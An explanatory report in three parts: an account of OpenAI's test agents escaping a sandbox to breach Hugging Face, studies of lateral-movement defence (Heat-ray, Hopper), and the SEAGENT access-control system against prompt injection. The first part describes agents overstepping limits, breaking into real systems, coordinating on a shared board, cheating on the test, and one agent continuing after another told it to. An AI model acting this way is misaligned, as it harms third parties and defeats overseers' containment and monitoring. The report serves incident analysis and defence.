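Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use of the service knocked it offline, much as a flood of routine requests had brought down OpenAI's clusters in 2024. Responders found signs of the administrator-level break-in on 5 July. They shut down the service, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions. They reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July, and the security tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), but the agents were back on the internet early on 8 July.

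The rebuild also wiped the message board as a side effect. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of the response were unaware of the board and its significance, although on-call responders had found it eight days earlier and another team had seen it in May. If the leaders had known about it, they could have asked why agents from separate tests were cooperating and whether they would do it again. Without that knowledge, they treated the incident as a compromised service to repair.

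### How Hugging Face found the intruders

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one production machine. They also downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the agents went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, over the weekend of 11–12 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not know which model was behind it. Its detection system, which uses a language model to sort through security telemetry, had exposed the intruders by combining several weak signals. Staff first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters could not distinguish incident responders from attackers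 and blocked the work. Staff then switched to an open model on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

Hugging Face admitted weaknesses in its detection in a longer report later in July. Several of its systems produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised the alerts to the right level of urgency, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's explanation that the successful route was hidden among thousands of failed attempts. Each failure looked minor, and a human intruder would probably have made far fewer.

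The agents got into five datasets containing solutions to ExploitGym and a related test. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

### 17 to 21 July at OpenAI

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual use of accounts connected with the package service. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and gained administrator control of a research cluster. This activity was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not yet connect the two.

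On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. This showed OpenAI that its own agents were responsible, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a reconstruction based on the company's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

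### When did OpenAI notice?

Published accounts differ considerably in what they say about how and when OpenAI learned what its agents were doing. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) says that its security team discovered the activity internally. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, emphasises that the company did not know about the breach of Hugging Face until a week after it happened. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says that OpenAI learned in late May that the agents had internet access.

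These accounts mostly describe different discoveries. One OpenAI team knew about the message board and the internet access in May, and responders knew about the board in June. The company found the break-in on its package service on 5 July and the wider intrusion into its own network on 19 July. On 20 July, with Hugging Face's help, it learned about the incident there. The July announcement is therefore right about OpenAI's own network but gives the company too much credit for the rest. The Next Web's account treats one team's knowledge as the whole company's.

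OpenAI's wording also varies between two documents it published the same day. Its technical report concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary, uses "should" instead of "could". The record of 27 June supports "should".

### Why a package service had so much reach

The service needed internet access to fetch packages, so the agents' isolation depended on the service using that access for nothing else. When it made other requests on the agents' behalf, it became a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. A list of the agents' permissions would still have shown no internet access.

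Many research workloads also used the service, through a common login that OpenAI had given them. Agents on separate tasks were supposed to work alone, but anything one of them left on the service was available to others. Saltzer and Schroeder saw this risk in shared mechanisms. The agents could use the shared login to write to the service, so they Didn't need to exploit a flaw to create the first message board. The notes stayed up for weeks, so one agent's discoveries could help agents that started much later. According to Willison, the research model began training on 11 June with access to notes from earlier models.

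OpenAI also seems to have treated the service as routine infrastructure. It responded fully to the break-in only when the service stopped working, and then concentrated on getting a safe version running again. Most companies treat package services this way, and it's usually reasonable. OpenAI now acknowledges that shared services can offer "transitive paths outside the intended environment", meaning that a sandbox can reach whatever its supporting services can reach.

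### A test score and reduced safeguards

The agents were trying to pass a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face engineer, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answers by cheating. They kept going because they had read about ExploitGym online and inferred that the scoring program would also check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the intrusion into Hugging Face gained them nothing, even in their scores. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700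 took part in the attack.

Training had encouraged some of this behavior. OpenAI found cases in which agents that lacked a tool they needed broke into another part of their environment instead and received a reward for finishing the task.

OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test. Its products use filters that block dangerous hacking requests, and a test with the filters on would partly measure the filters. This is a good reason to switch them off if the sandbox contains the agents. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. But a single agent that found a way out could still have posted it for the others.

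The lack of monitoring is harder to justify. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of misbehaviour, but not during these tests. A monitor that only alerts people would not have changed the scores. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI developed its current methods knowing about this incident, so the next incident may be harder to spot. Someone also has to act on an alert, and nobody acted on the one raised on 27 June.

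### What the two companies changed

OpenAI first fixed the flaw it knew about and removed new workloads' access to the shared login, but the agents found another way out within two days. After 20 July, the company removed the package service from that research environment. Its new design bars high-risk work from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service. It also adds a second layer of network controls outside the sandbox, which still contains an agent that escapes the sandbox. These changes limit the service's reach instead of fixing a particular flaw, but they make work somewhat harder for researchers who need packages or web pages.

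The new rules for responders address the decision of 27 June. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Staff would now need a reason to let a run continue, whereas the June run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. The 30-minute limit is also much shorter than the 13 hours that the agents needed at Hugging Face.

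But the rule depends on how the company classifies an alert. Scanning by agents in a hacking test might not have counted as severe, in which case the 30-minute limit would not have applied. OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents, which would have covered the message board. It is also specifying which teams must respond and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. Under those rules, the May team's observation might have reached the people who handled the outage in July.

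OpenAI was slow to stop the agents even after it decided to stop them. The company reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, then found another version running and shut it down on 29 July. It is building tools that can halt a whole type of test at once, and wants software to end a run if nobody answers an alert.

OpenAI now requires its reasoning monitors to run whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. It is also changing its training to reward agents for recognising a broken task and stopping, and to teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. During the incident, one agent had doubts about running code on Hugging Face's systems but continued after another agent told it to go ahead. Better training could remove the cause of such behaviour, but it is the hardest remedy to verify in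 advance. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards.

Hugging Face fixed the flaws the agents had used to get in, replaced the affected credentials and tightened the limits on what can run in its clusters. Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the security training organisation SANS, reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because responders could not tell leftover test code from real malware. Hugging Face also arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, as the worst of the intrusion had come at a weekend. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends, though OpenAI does not say whether that affected its response.

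### Was it unprecedented?

OpenAI called the intrusion "an unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July. Within a week, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argued that the main lessons were "older than the headline", namely that organisations should isolate any system that runs code, limit what machine accounts can do and replace those accounts' credentials often. The article also advised readers to treat OpenAI's account partly as marketing, since a story about a dangerously capable model makes the company that built it look good.

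The suspicion of marketing looks weaker now. In August OpenAI disclosed that its staff had seen the misuse and let the test continue, a damaging admission for the company. The article's description of the techniques as mundane also needs some qualification, because the agents found several previously unreported flaws. Lee, who co-wrote a separate analysis of the breach, describes it as the first publicly documented fully autonomous attack. It ran for about four days without a person directing it.

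Still, most of the weaknesses that let in this new kind of intruder were familiar. They included a shared login, a supporting service with a connection its users lacked, and, according to OpenAI's Black Hat talk, service accounts with too many permissions. OpenAI writes that least privilege, segmentation and strong authentication remain as important as ever.

The outside researchers who investigated at OpenAI think that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The failure of the early July repairs supports this view, since patching one flaw at a time works badly against hundreds of agents looking for the next one. But OpenAI had not properly separated its package service from the internet, so the incident shows little about how the agents would have done against a network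 well segmented from the start.

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) puts more weight on missed warnings and weak governance. That reading fits the dates best. On 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers, stopping the run and investigating the message board would have required no new technology.

### Other breaches during AI tests

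In an update of 28 July, OpenAI reported that during the incident its agents had also used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four services besides Hugging Face. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read from the remaining two. OpenAI had also found a few such cases in other tests.

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Anthropic attributed its incidents to failures in the testing environment. Security experts saw a broader need for stronger operational controls, according to Simmons (2026) in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*. The two explanations are compatible because keeping tests separate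 from real systems is an operational control.

Outsiders know about most of these events because the companies chose to describe them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation that had already documented 44 incidents of agent misbehaviour, wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did.

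The European Union already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. But The Next Web points out that this duty begins once a model is on the market, and the research model that led the intrusion never was. In the United States, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, after 15 states had asked the company to preserve its documents.

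## Chains of logins: two studies of large organisations

At Target and Hugging Face, the intruders reached important machines by using each machine to get into the next. A company can defend itself against such chains by working out in advance which ones its permissions allow and breaking the worst, or by searching its login records for somebody moving along one. Researchers at Microsoft tried the first approach on an organisation with almost 200,000 machines and published the results in 2009. A team from Dropbox and several research institutions tried the second on 15 months of Dropbox's logins. Both studies predate today's AI agents, but security teams still use both approaches.

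### Reach as a graph

Defenders can draw a network as a graph, a set of points joined by links. The points are accounts, groups of accounts and machines. A link from one point to another means that whoever controls the first can also control the second. For example, an account that has permission to administer a machine has a link to that machine.

Links also run the other way, from a machine to every account logged in there. The machine holds proof of each user's identity, much like a browser's session token, and an intruder who takes over the machine can use it.

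A critical system is exposed to every point that has a path to it, so a computer can follow links to answer Saltzer and Schroeder's question about whether O'Hara can get at file X.

Suppose a small company has six employees with a laptop each, a print server, a payroll server and an administrator called Dana, who also has a laptop. The six employees belong to a staff group with administrative rights on the print server, so that they can restart it themselves. Only Dana has rights on the payroll server, and she is logged in to the print server to fix a fault. An intruder on any employee's laptop could use the group's rights to take control of the print server, then act as Dana to get into the payroll server. Eight machines therefore have a path to the payroll server: the six employees' laptops, the print server and Dana's laptop.

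| Link removed | Machines with a path to payroll |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| One employee's membership of the staff group | 7 |
| The group's rights on the print server | 2 |
| Dana's login on the print server | 1 |
| Dana's rights on the payroll server | 0 |

The last change exposes the fewest machines but leaves nobody to run the payroll. Ending Dana's login on the print server reduces the exposed machines from eight to one, and causes little disruption if Dana can repair the server some other way.

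### Heat-ray: which links to cut

Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, built this kind of graph for a large, unnamed organisation. Their records covered eight and a half days in March 2007 and included 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 groups. About 4.5 million links joined them. More than 80% of these links were group memberships, and only about 131,000 were logins.

They first calculated how many other machines an intruder could take over from each of 1,000 machines, picked at random from those where somebody had logged in during the period. From 981 of them, an intruder could take over more than 1,000 others.

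This calculation assumes that everyone who logged in to a machine that week will do so again, which exaggerates the danger if some never return. The researchers therefore also assumed the opposite, that an intruder could use a login only at the moment it happened. From a typical starting machine, the intruder could still take over more than 700 others within a day.

No administrator can review 4.5 million links, so Heat-ray looks for the few whose removal would help most. It treats this as a "sparsest cut" problem: finding the links whose removal separates the most pairs of machines with the least burden. In the payroll example, it would favour removing the staff group's rights on the print server. This separates 12 pairs, because each of the six laptops loses its path to both servers, whereas ending Dana's login separates only seven. The ranking differs from the table's because Heat-ray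 does not distinguish critical systems from other machines. Dunagan and colleagues also considered the loss of thousands of ordinary desktops unacceptable.

An exact solution would take far too long on a graph of this size. Heat-ray instead samples some starting points, finds the shortest paths to and from each, and counts how many of those paths cross each link. It uses this count to estimate how much removing the link would help, and the calculation takes about a minute.

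The benefit of cutting a link has to be weighed against the disruption to people's work, which the graph does not show. For example, a link might be the only way for an administrator to update a server. Heat-ray starts by assuming that cutting any link would be equally disruptive. It presents 900 proposals, some for single links and some for whole sets, such as all of one group's rights. The administrator can mark each proposal as "cut", "keep" or "no opinion". If they cut a link, Heat-ray infers that the disruption is smaller than the estimated benefit, and if they keep it, Heat-ray infers that the disruption is larger.

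A standard machine-learning method then uses these answers to estimate the cost of every other link, so nobody has to write down why a particular group needs its rights. The method relies on 12 simple counts, such as how many accounts or machines connect to each end. The next round uses the new costs, so it should include fewer proposals that the administrator would reject.

After one round, the number of sampled machines from which an intruder could reach more than 1,000 others fell from 981 to 453. After ten rounds it was 41, a reduction of 96%. The ten rounds took less than three hours and produced 9,000 proposals, of which the researchers accepted 1,745. (Their breakdown by type adds up to 2,217, and they do not explain the difference.)

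The first round achieved more than half of this with only 78 changes. Nine of them removed administrative rights from large groups, some with thousands of members. The other 69 changed automated jobs that had been logging in to many machines with a powerful account, which left that account exposed on all of them. Few people pay attention to such jobs as long as the jobs run properly. From the third round on, most of the changes limited where powerful administrators could log in, as in Dana's case.

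Choosing the right links mattered more than removing many of them. The researchers also tried a simpler rule that ranked groups by their number of members multiplied by the number of machines they controlled. It removed the rights of 167 groups, seven more than Heat-ray did, but more than half of the sampled machines could still start a large spread. The administrators' feedback helped mainly in later rounds. When the researchers gave every link the same cost throughout, the result was only 2.6% worse over the first two rounds, when the best cuts were obvious, but about 21% worse over the next six.

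The researchers calculated the 96% by deleting links from the graph. They marked the proposals themselves, following guidelines they had worked out with the organisation's administrators. The organisation did fix problems as they came up, but the researchers do not report measuring the network again. The study also covers only one organisation, though others could do much better than 981 out of 1,000 and still have a serious problem.

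Finding and closing such paths is now a commercial service called attack path management. SpecterOps (2025), which sells it, says the main focus is almost always on restricting access to the most powerful accounts. This focus is narrower than Heat-ray's and closer to the case of the payroll table, where one system matters more than the rest.

### Hopper: spotting somebody on the path

Some links have to stay because people need them, so an intruder will usually have some path left. In *Hopper*, Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) tried to detect intruders moving along such paths at the online file storage company Dropbox. They used records of 784,459,506 successful logins between the company's internal machines, from January 2019 to the start of April 2020. They represented these as a graph in which each point is a machine and each link is a login, labelled with its time and the account used.

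A login record shows which account was used but not who used it. Suppose somebody logs in from Alice's laptop to a server as Alice, and an hour later somebody logs in from that server to a second one as Bob. Bob may have been working on the first server, or the person who logged in as Alice may have obtained Bob's credentials and used them.

Hopper works backwards from each login to find one or more possible paths that led to it. It looks for every login in the previous 24 hours to the machine where that login began, then repeats the search for each of those earlier logins. The 24-hour window matches the longest session Dropbox allowed. Hopper normally attributes each path to the owner of the laptop where it starts.

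A path is suspicious if it has two features:

- It switches to credentials that do not belong to the person who started it.
- It reaches a machine that this person has not used in the past month.

The reasoning is that intruders move through a network because their first victim lacks access to what they want, so they eventually have to use someone else's access. An employee may well do something unusual, such as logging in to an unfamiliar server while covering for a colleague, but normally does it under their own name.

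If the switch of credentials is clear and the machine is new, Hopper raises an alert. If Bob had also logged in to the first server that day, the switch is uncertain, so Hopper scores how rare the path is. The score depends on how often the logins before and after the possible switch have occurred, and how often anyone has gone from the path's first machine to its last. Hopper then raises an alert only if the path ranks among the most suspicious of the past month. The security team decides how many of these alerts it has time to check, and the researchers allowed an average of five a day.

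Dropbox knew of no real lateral movement in its records, so the researchers added 326 simulated attacks. Some spread to every machine they could, as ransomware does, while others moved stealthily towards one important server. Dropbox's red team carried out one more attack on the live network. Hopper detected 309 of the 327 attacks (94.5%), including the red team's, and raised about nine false alarms a day. An earlier detector, which flagged unusual logins, raised nearly eight times as many false alarms to detect the same number of attacks.

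Nine of the 18 missed attacks involved errors in the records, such as a laptop listed under the wrong owner. The other nine kept to well-used routes. Mundane problems also caused many false alarms. About 40% of the false alarms from the rule for clear switches came from administrators setting up laptops at a remote office that the researchers' filters did not cover.

The detection rate is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers wrote both the detector and the program that generated the attacks, and the two reflect the same ideas about how intruders behave. The red team's attack is better evidence, because the researchers did not look at its records until they had finished designing Hopper, but it is only one attack.

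Dropbox also worked hard to limit each employee's access. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that in a company where many people have powerful accounts, an intruder might never need to switch credentials. They think such a company would gain more from tightening permissions than from any detector.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Dropbox recorded about 1.7 million logins a day. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would raise 1,700 false alarms a day. To raise no more than nine a day, it could wrongly flag at most about one login in 190,000.

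Hopper's published false-alarm rate of 0.12% is slightly worse than 0.1%, but it applies only to the logins that remained after the researchers discarded more than 99% of them. They did this before using Hopper to look for attacks. Most of the discarded logins were records that Windows creates when somebody does something such as printing a document, and they give nobody real access to the other machine. More than 16 million others came from about 30 automated connections, such as servers copying files to one another. This left about 7,400 logins a day during the 13-month test, so a rate of 0.12% meant about nine false alarms a day.

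The filtering was therefore the main reason the alerts were manageable. It was sensible, since Dropbox's security team reviewed the list of automated connections and the accounts behind them had few permissions. But Hopper excluded these low-privilege channels completely, so an intruder who misused one would not have appeared in its graph.

Axelsson (1999) had already argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in a detector's performance. Intrusions are so rare that even a small error rate on normal activity produces far more false alarms than true ones. If Dropbox had one intrusion of this kind a year, its analysts would have to check almost 3,300 false alerts to find the real one.

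That is tedious, but a person can read nine alerts a day properly. Target's team was assessing hundreds a day when it dismissed the warning of its breach.

### Newer detectors, retested

Many newer detectors use machine learning to predict which connections a network would normally have, and flag the unlikely ones. Researchers often test them on a dataset released by Los Alamos National Laboratory in 2015, which covers 58 days on a real network and includes attacks by a red team. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) calls this dataset the "definitive proving ground" for work on lateral movement.

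*On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors* (Larroche, 2026) found that researchers had often made the test too easy. Some kept only the logins that used one protocol, the one the red team used. Another group of researchers removed most of the users whose accounts the red team had not compromised. A real defender could not do this, because they would not know in advance which accounts the intruder had.

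Larroche, who works at France's national cybersecurity agency, retested three widely cited detectors without these shortcuts. The test set had 369,569,626 logins, of which 702 (about one in 526,000) were malicious. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a detector would raise about 370,000 false alarms.

Argus, the best of the three, had a reported average precision of 32%, which is roughly the share of its alerts that are real, averaged over stricter and looser settings. In the retest, its average precision was 0.09%. Another common score, which doesn't account for how rare attacks are, fell only from 99.8% to 98.4%, so a buyer who saw only that score would have noticed almost nothing wrong.

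The detectors may be a little more useful than this suggests. All the labelled attacks at Los Alamos belonged to one simulated intrusion, and almost all came from the same computer, so an analyst who caught a few could probably have found the rest. But on a second dataset, from the American defence research agency DARPA, the three detectors did about as well as guessing when Larroche counted only lateral movement. Larroche concludes that detecting lateral movement "remains an open problem".

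Hopper also left out most of its data, but used rules that a company can apply before it knows of any intrusion. Larroche's criticism still applies in part, mainly because intruders can use automated accounts too.

King, Trindade and colleagues (2026) describe a newer detector in *CyberGFM*. They treat a series of connections between machines like a sentence and train a language model to fill in the missing machine. They report an average precision of 76% on the Los Alamos data, more than twice the previous best. Larroche did not retest CyberGFM, so it is unclear how well it would do under the stricter rules.

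### Do the patterns hold for AI agents?

Hopper's designers assumed that intruders would move between machines manually, and excluded malicious software that spreads by itself. They also relied on the habits of Dropbox's employees, who mostly logged in directly to the few machines they needed for their jobs. AI agents may not behave like those intruders or employees.

An agent that works through its user's account may never switch credentials, and the login records then show only the user. *Back to the Future*, a post by the US standards institute NIST, warns that people commonly share their own credentials with agents, which makes it hard to tell afterwards who did what.

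An agent with its own account has the opposite problem. Each time an employee starts it, the path may switch from the employee's credentials to the agent's, which Hopper treats as a sign of an intruder. Something similar happened at Dropbox when employees ran scripts that used service accounts. Hopper ignored about 42,000 of these logins after the security team confirmed that the accounts had limited powers. An agent for general errands needs access to many more systems, so exempting it in the same way would be risky.

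The other feature, a visit to an unfamiliar machine, may also become less informative. NIST notes that agents can try several routes to a goal and use tools or data that nobody expected. An agent doing legitimate work could therefore set off false alarms every day. A very regular agent could instead set off too few alarms, since *From Noise to Signal* (2026) points out that steady automated activity can come to look statistically normal to a detector, even when no person could plausibly keep it up.

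Shared agents would make the paths harder to reconstruct. If 50 employees log in to an agent's server in a day and the server then connects to other machines, Hopper has 50 possible starting points for each connection. Ho and colleagues consider this ambiguity one of the biggest challenges for their method. Dropbox largely avoided it because few employees went through a shared server to reach another one. Agents can also pursue several routes at once. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) lists this among their advantages over human testers on a university network of about 8,000 machines.

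Some of what agents do may be easier to detect. The agents at Hugging Face, for example, made thousands of failed attempts. Hopper analysed only successful logins, though its designers suggested adding failed ones later.

Microsoft now offers a service that learns what is normal for each agent instead of relying on patterns learned from people. It flags agents that use unfamiliar resources, sign in unusually often or try to reach something they are not authorised to use. All its checks currently run offline, after the activity, which could be too slow for agents as fast as those at Hugging Face. The service also covers only agents with an identity on Microsoft's platform.

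A company first has to know which of its programs are agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) argues that behaviour alone cannot show this, because an agent and an ordinary script may do the same things. Its detector looks for programs that both communicate with an AI model and act on the machine, for example by running other programs. In February, NIST (2026) published a concept paper for a project on identifying and authorising agents. A later NIST post recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to the person or system that operates it, with narrow permissions and short-lived credentials. That identity would at least establish whose habits a detector should compare with the agent's. Experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) thought that looking for unusual behaviour was the most practical way to detect new threats from AI, but this method has a mixed record in cybersecurity.

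Heat-ray's approach depends much less on how an intruder behaves. If Dana never logs in to the print server, neither a person nor an agent can take over Dana's session there. But any remaining links are more dangerous when hundreds of agents are looking for them.

Heat-ray's graph of logins, group memberships and administrative rights also leaves out the text that an agent reads, so a malicious calendar invitation or support ticket would not appear in it. Blocking that route requires rules on how agents use their tools, such as those in the SEAGENT system.

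## Access rules for AI agents: the SEAGENT system

Suppose an employee asks a company's AI agent to show all employee salaries. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, because it also does administrative work there. If the agent answers, the login records will show only that the agent used a database it uses often.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, use this example to define a confused deputy formally. They write a company's permissions as a set R of pairs, where (x, y) means that x may access y. An agent that accesses a resource at a user's request is a confused deputy if

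(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R.

In words, the condition is that the user may not access the resource, but the agent may and does so for the user. Hardy's compiler meets this condition, with the billing file as the resource. The ServiceNow test, in which a planted ticket steered an administrator's agent, meets it only if the "user" is the ticket's author, because the administrator was allowed to read the restricted ticket. With agents, the "user" can mean the person typing or the author of something the agent has read.

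Siu and colleagues call an action secure if it passes four checks: the agent is pursuing a permitted task, the action serves that task, the instructions come from an authenticated source, and information flows only where the permissions allow. They say the salary request fails the third check, but under their formula a source passes that check once it has logged in, as the employee has. The request would fail the fourth check when the agent sends the salaries to somebody with no right to them.

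These checks are much easier to define than to carry out. For example, the third requires knowing which text in a language model's input caused it to act, and Siu and colleagues consider that an open problem. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) introduced SEAGENT, which avoids the problem by applying fixed rules to a record of where information has travelled.

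### Escalation as doing more than the task needs

Ji and colleagues model an agent system as a set of users, agents, tools and reference databases. Each agent has a language model, tools and a memory. A round begins when a user makes a request. An agent can then call a tool or message another agent, and the results may lead to more calls and messages. The round ends when no agent takes another action.

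The SEAGENT paper defines T_q as the smallest set of actions that would fulfil a request q. An agent escalates its privileges if it takes any action outside T_q. This applies least privilege to each request, so an agent that is allowed to unlock the front door still escalates if it unlocks the door when asked for a web search. The details of an action also count, so paying the right bill into the wrong account is an escalation.

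SEAGENT checks for flows of information that tend to accompany an escalation, such as text from a stranger leading to a bank transfer. It does not work out T_q, which, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge, is unknown when the request arrives.

SEAGENT also assumes that tools come from a trusted supplier, that agents escalate their privileges only when hostile outside input prompts them to, and that an agent working alone is trustworthy. In a group of agents, however, some may come from third parties and carry malicious instructions.

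### Labels, a graph and four rules

Before the system runs, somebody labels every tool, agent and database.

| Label | Applies to | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Tools | Local, external, physical |
| Action | Tools | Read, write, execute |
| Sensitivity | Tools | Low, moderate, high |
| Privacy | Tools, databases | General, personal |
| Integrity | Tools, databases, agents | Trusted, unfiltered |

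The privacy and integrity labels on a tool describe what it returns. "Unfiltered" means that the output might contain planted instructions.

During a round, SEAGENT builds a graph of how information passes between the user, agents and tools. It starts with a link from the user to the first agent. Each tool call adds a link from the agent to the tool, and each result adds a link back. A path from one tool to another means that the first tool's output could have influenced the call to the second. These links last for one round, unlike Heat-ray's, which represented standing permissions and logins.

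SEAGENT checks each call after the agent has chosen the tool and its inputs but before the tool runs. It compares the graph with its rules, starting with the most specific, and applies the first that matches. A rule can allow the call, block it or ask the user. If no rule matches, the call goes ahead, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder recommended denying access by default.

Ji and colleagues wrote four rules for their tests, all of which block the call:

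- Unfiltered output from an external tool must not lead to a write or execute action of moderate or high sensitivity.
- Highly sensitive personal data must not lead to the tool that sends email.
- An unfiltered database must not lead to any tool above low sensitivity.
- An unfiltered agent must not lead to any tool above low sensitivity, even through another agent.

The first rule would have stopped a calendar invitation from opening the windows of a flat, provided that somebody had labelled the calendar external and unfiltered. It would have worked however the sender worded the invitation, which is an advantage over software that looks for suspicious phrases. But the rule could also block a user who wants the heating on an hour before the first meeting in their calendar, because that request also uses the calendar to control the boiler. A company could have SEAGENT ask the user in such cases,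 though this would interrupt the user more often. Users can respond by permanently allowing the same pattern, so a user who is tired of the questions can gradually switch off the protection.

SEAGENT clears the graph and the agent's memory after each round of a conversation, and stores past requests and results separately, with their sources. A language model picks out the entries that the next request needs, and SEAGENT restores their text and their links in the graph. If SEAGENT kept the whole graph indefinitely, a web search in the morning would make a harmless request in the afternoon look suspicious. If it cleared only the graph, the agent would still remember the search results, and an instruction planted in them could take effect later without leaving a path in the graph.

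### What happens to the salary request

Suppose the company labels its salary tool as local, read, high sensitivity, personal and trusted. When the employee makes the request, the agent, which is also trusted, tries to call the tool. The graph now runs from the employee to the agent to the salary tool.

None of the four rules matches, because the round has involved no external tool, unfiltered database or unfiltered agent, and nobody is sending an email. SEAGENT therefore allows the call, so the employee gets the salary data.

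This is not an escalation under the definition that Ji and colleagues use, which compares an action with what the user wants. The employee asked for the salaries, so reading them belongs to the smallest set of actions that fulfils the request. The condition in Siu and colleagues instead compares the action with what the user is allowed to have.

A better rule would not be easy to add, because although the graph includes the employee, SEAGENT has no labels for users and its rule language cannot refer to them. A rule that blocked the salary tool would also block the payroll staff. A rule that required the user's approval would let the employee approve their own access to the salaries.

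SEAGENT keeps each user's history and graph separate, so one user's text cannot influence another user's session. Ji and colleagues rely on this separation to defend against malicious users and did not test it further. The separation does not limit what a user can ask for.

The simplest remedy is to have the personnel database check the employee's permissions as well as the agent's, so that it can refuse the request without relying on SEAGENT.

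### What the tests showed

Ji and colleagues compared SEAGENT with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that puts each tool in its own compartment and has a central planner assign the work. They used two sets of simulated attacks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and a set of ordinary tasks called API-Bank.

| Measure | Unprotected agent | IsolateGPT | SEAGENT |
|---|---|---|---|
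| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Successful attacks through a poisoned database, InjecAgent | 50–80% | 43–55% via the planner, 3–6% via a compartment | 0% |
| Correct tool calls, one-tool tasks | 70% | 54% | 75% |
| Correct tool calls, two-tool tasks | 79% | 37% | 71% |
| Correct tool calls, longer tasks | 63% | 37% | 68% |
| Harmless tasks flagged as attacks | – | 5–18% | 0–5% |
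| Average time per task | 10–16 s | 22–64 s | 9–13 s |

The zeros are plausible, because a fixed rule blocks every attack that follows a forbidden path. They also depend on correct labels, which Ji and colleagues supplied for these particular tools. They had no large collection of confused deputy attacks and tested only one scenario, in which a malicious browser agent asked a smart-lock agent to open the front door and SEAGENT blocked the request.

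The false alarms are harder to judge because Ji and colleagues measured blocking on one set of tasks and usefulness on another. The results therefore do not show how often the rules would interfere with legitimate tasks in the settings where they stopped the attacks. Both false alarms on API-Bank occurred when an agent used Wikipedia, which Ji and colleagues had labelled unfiltered, and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. They suggest labelling Wikipedia trusted in a real deployment, which would remove these false alarms. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, and under their own labelling instructions, material from public channels should be treated as unfiltered.

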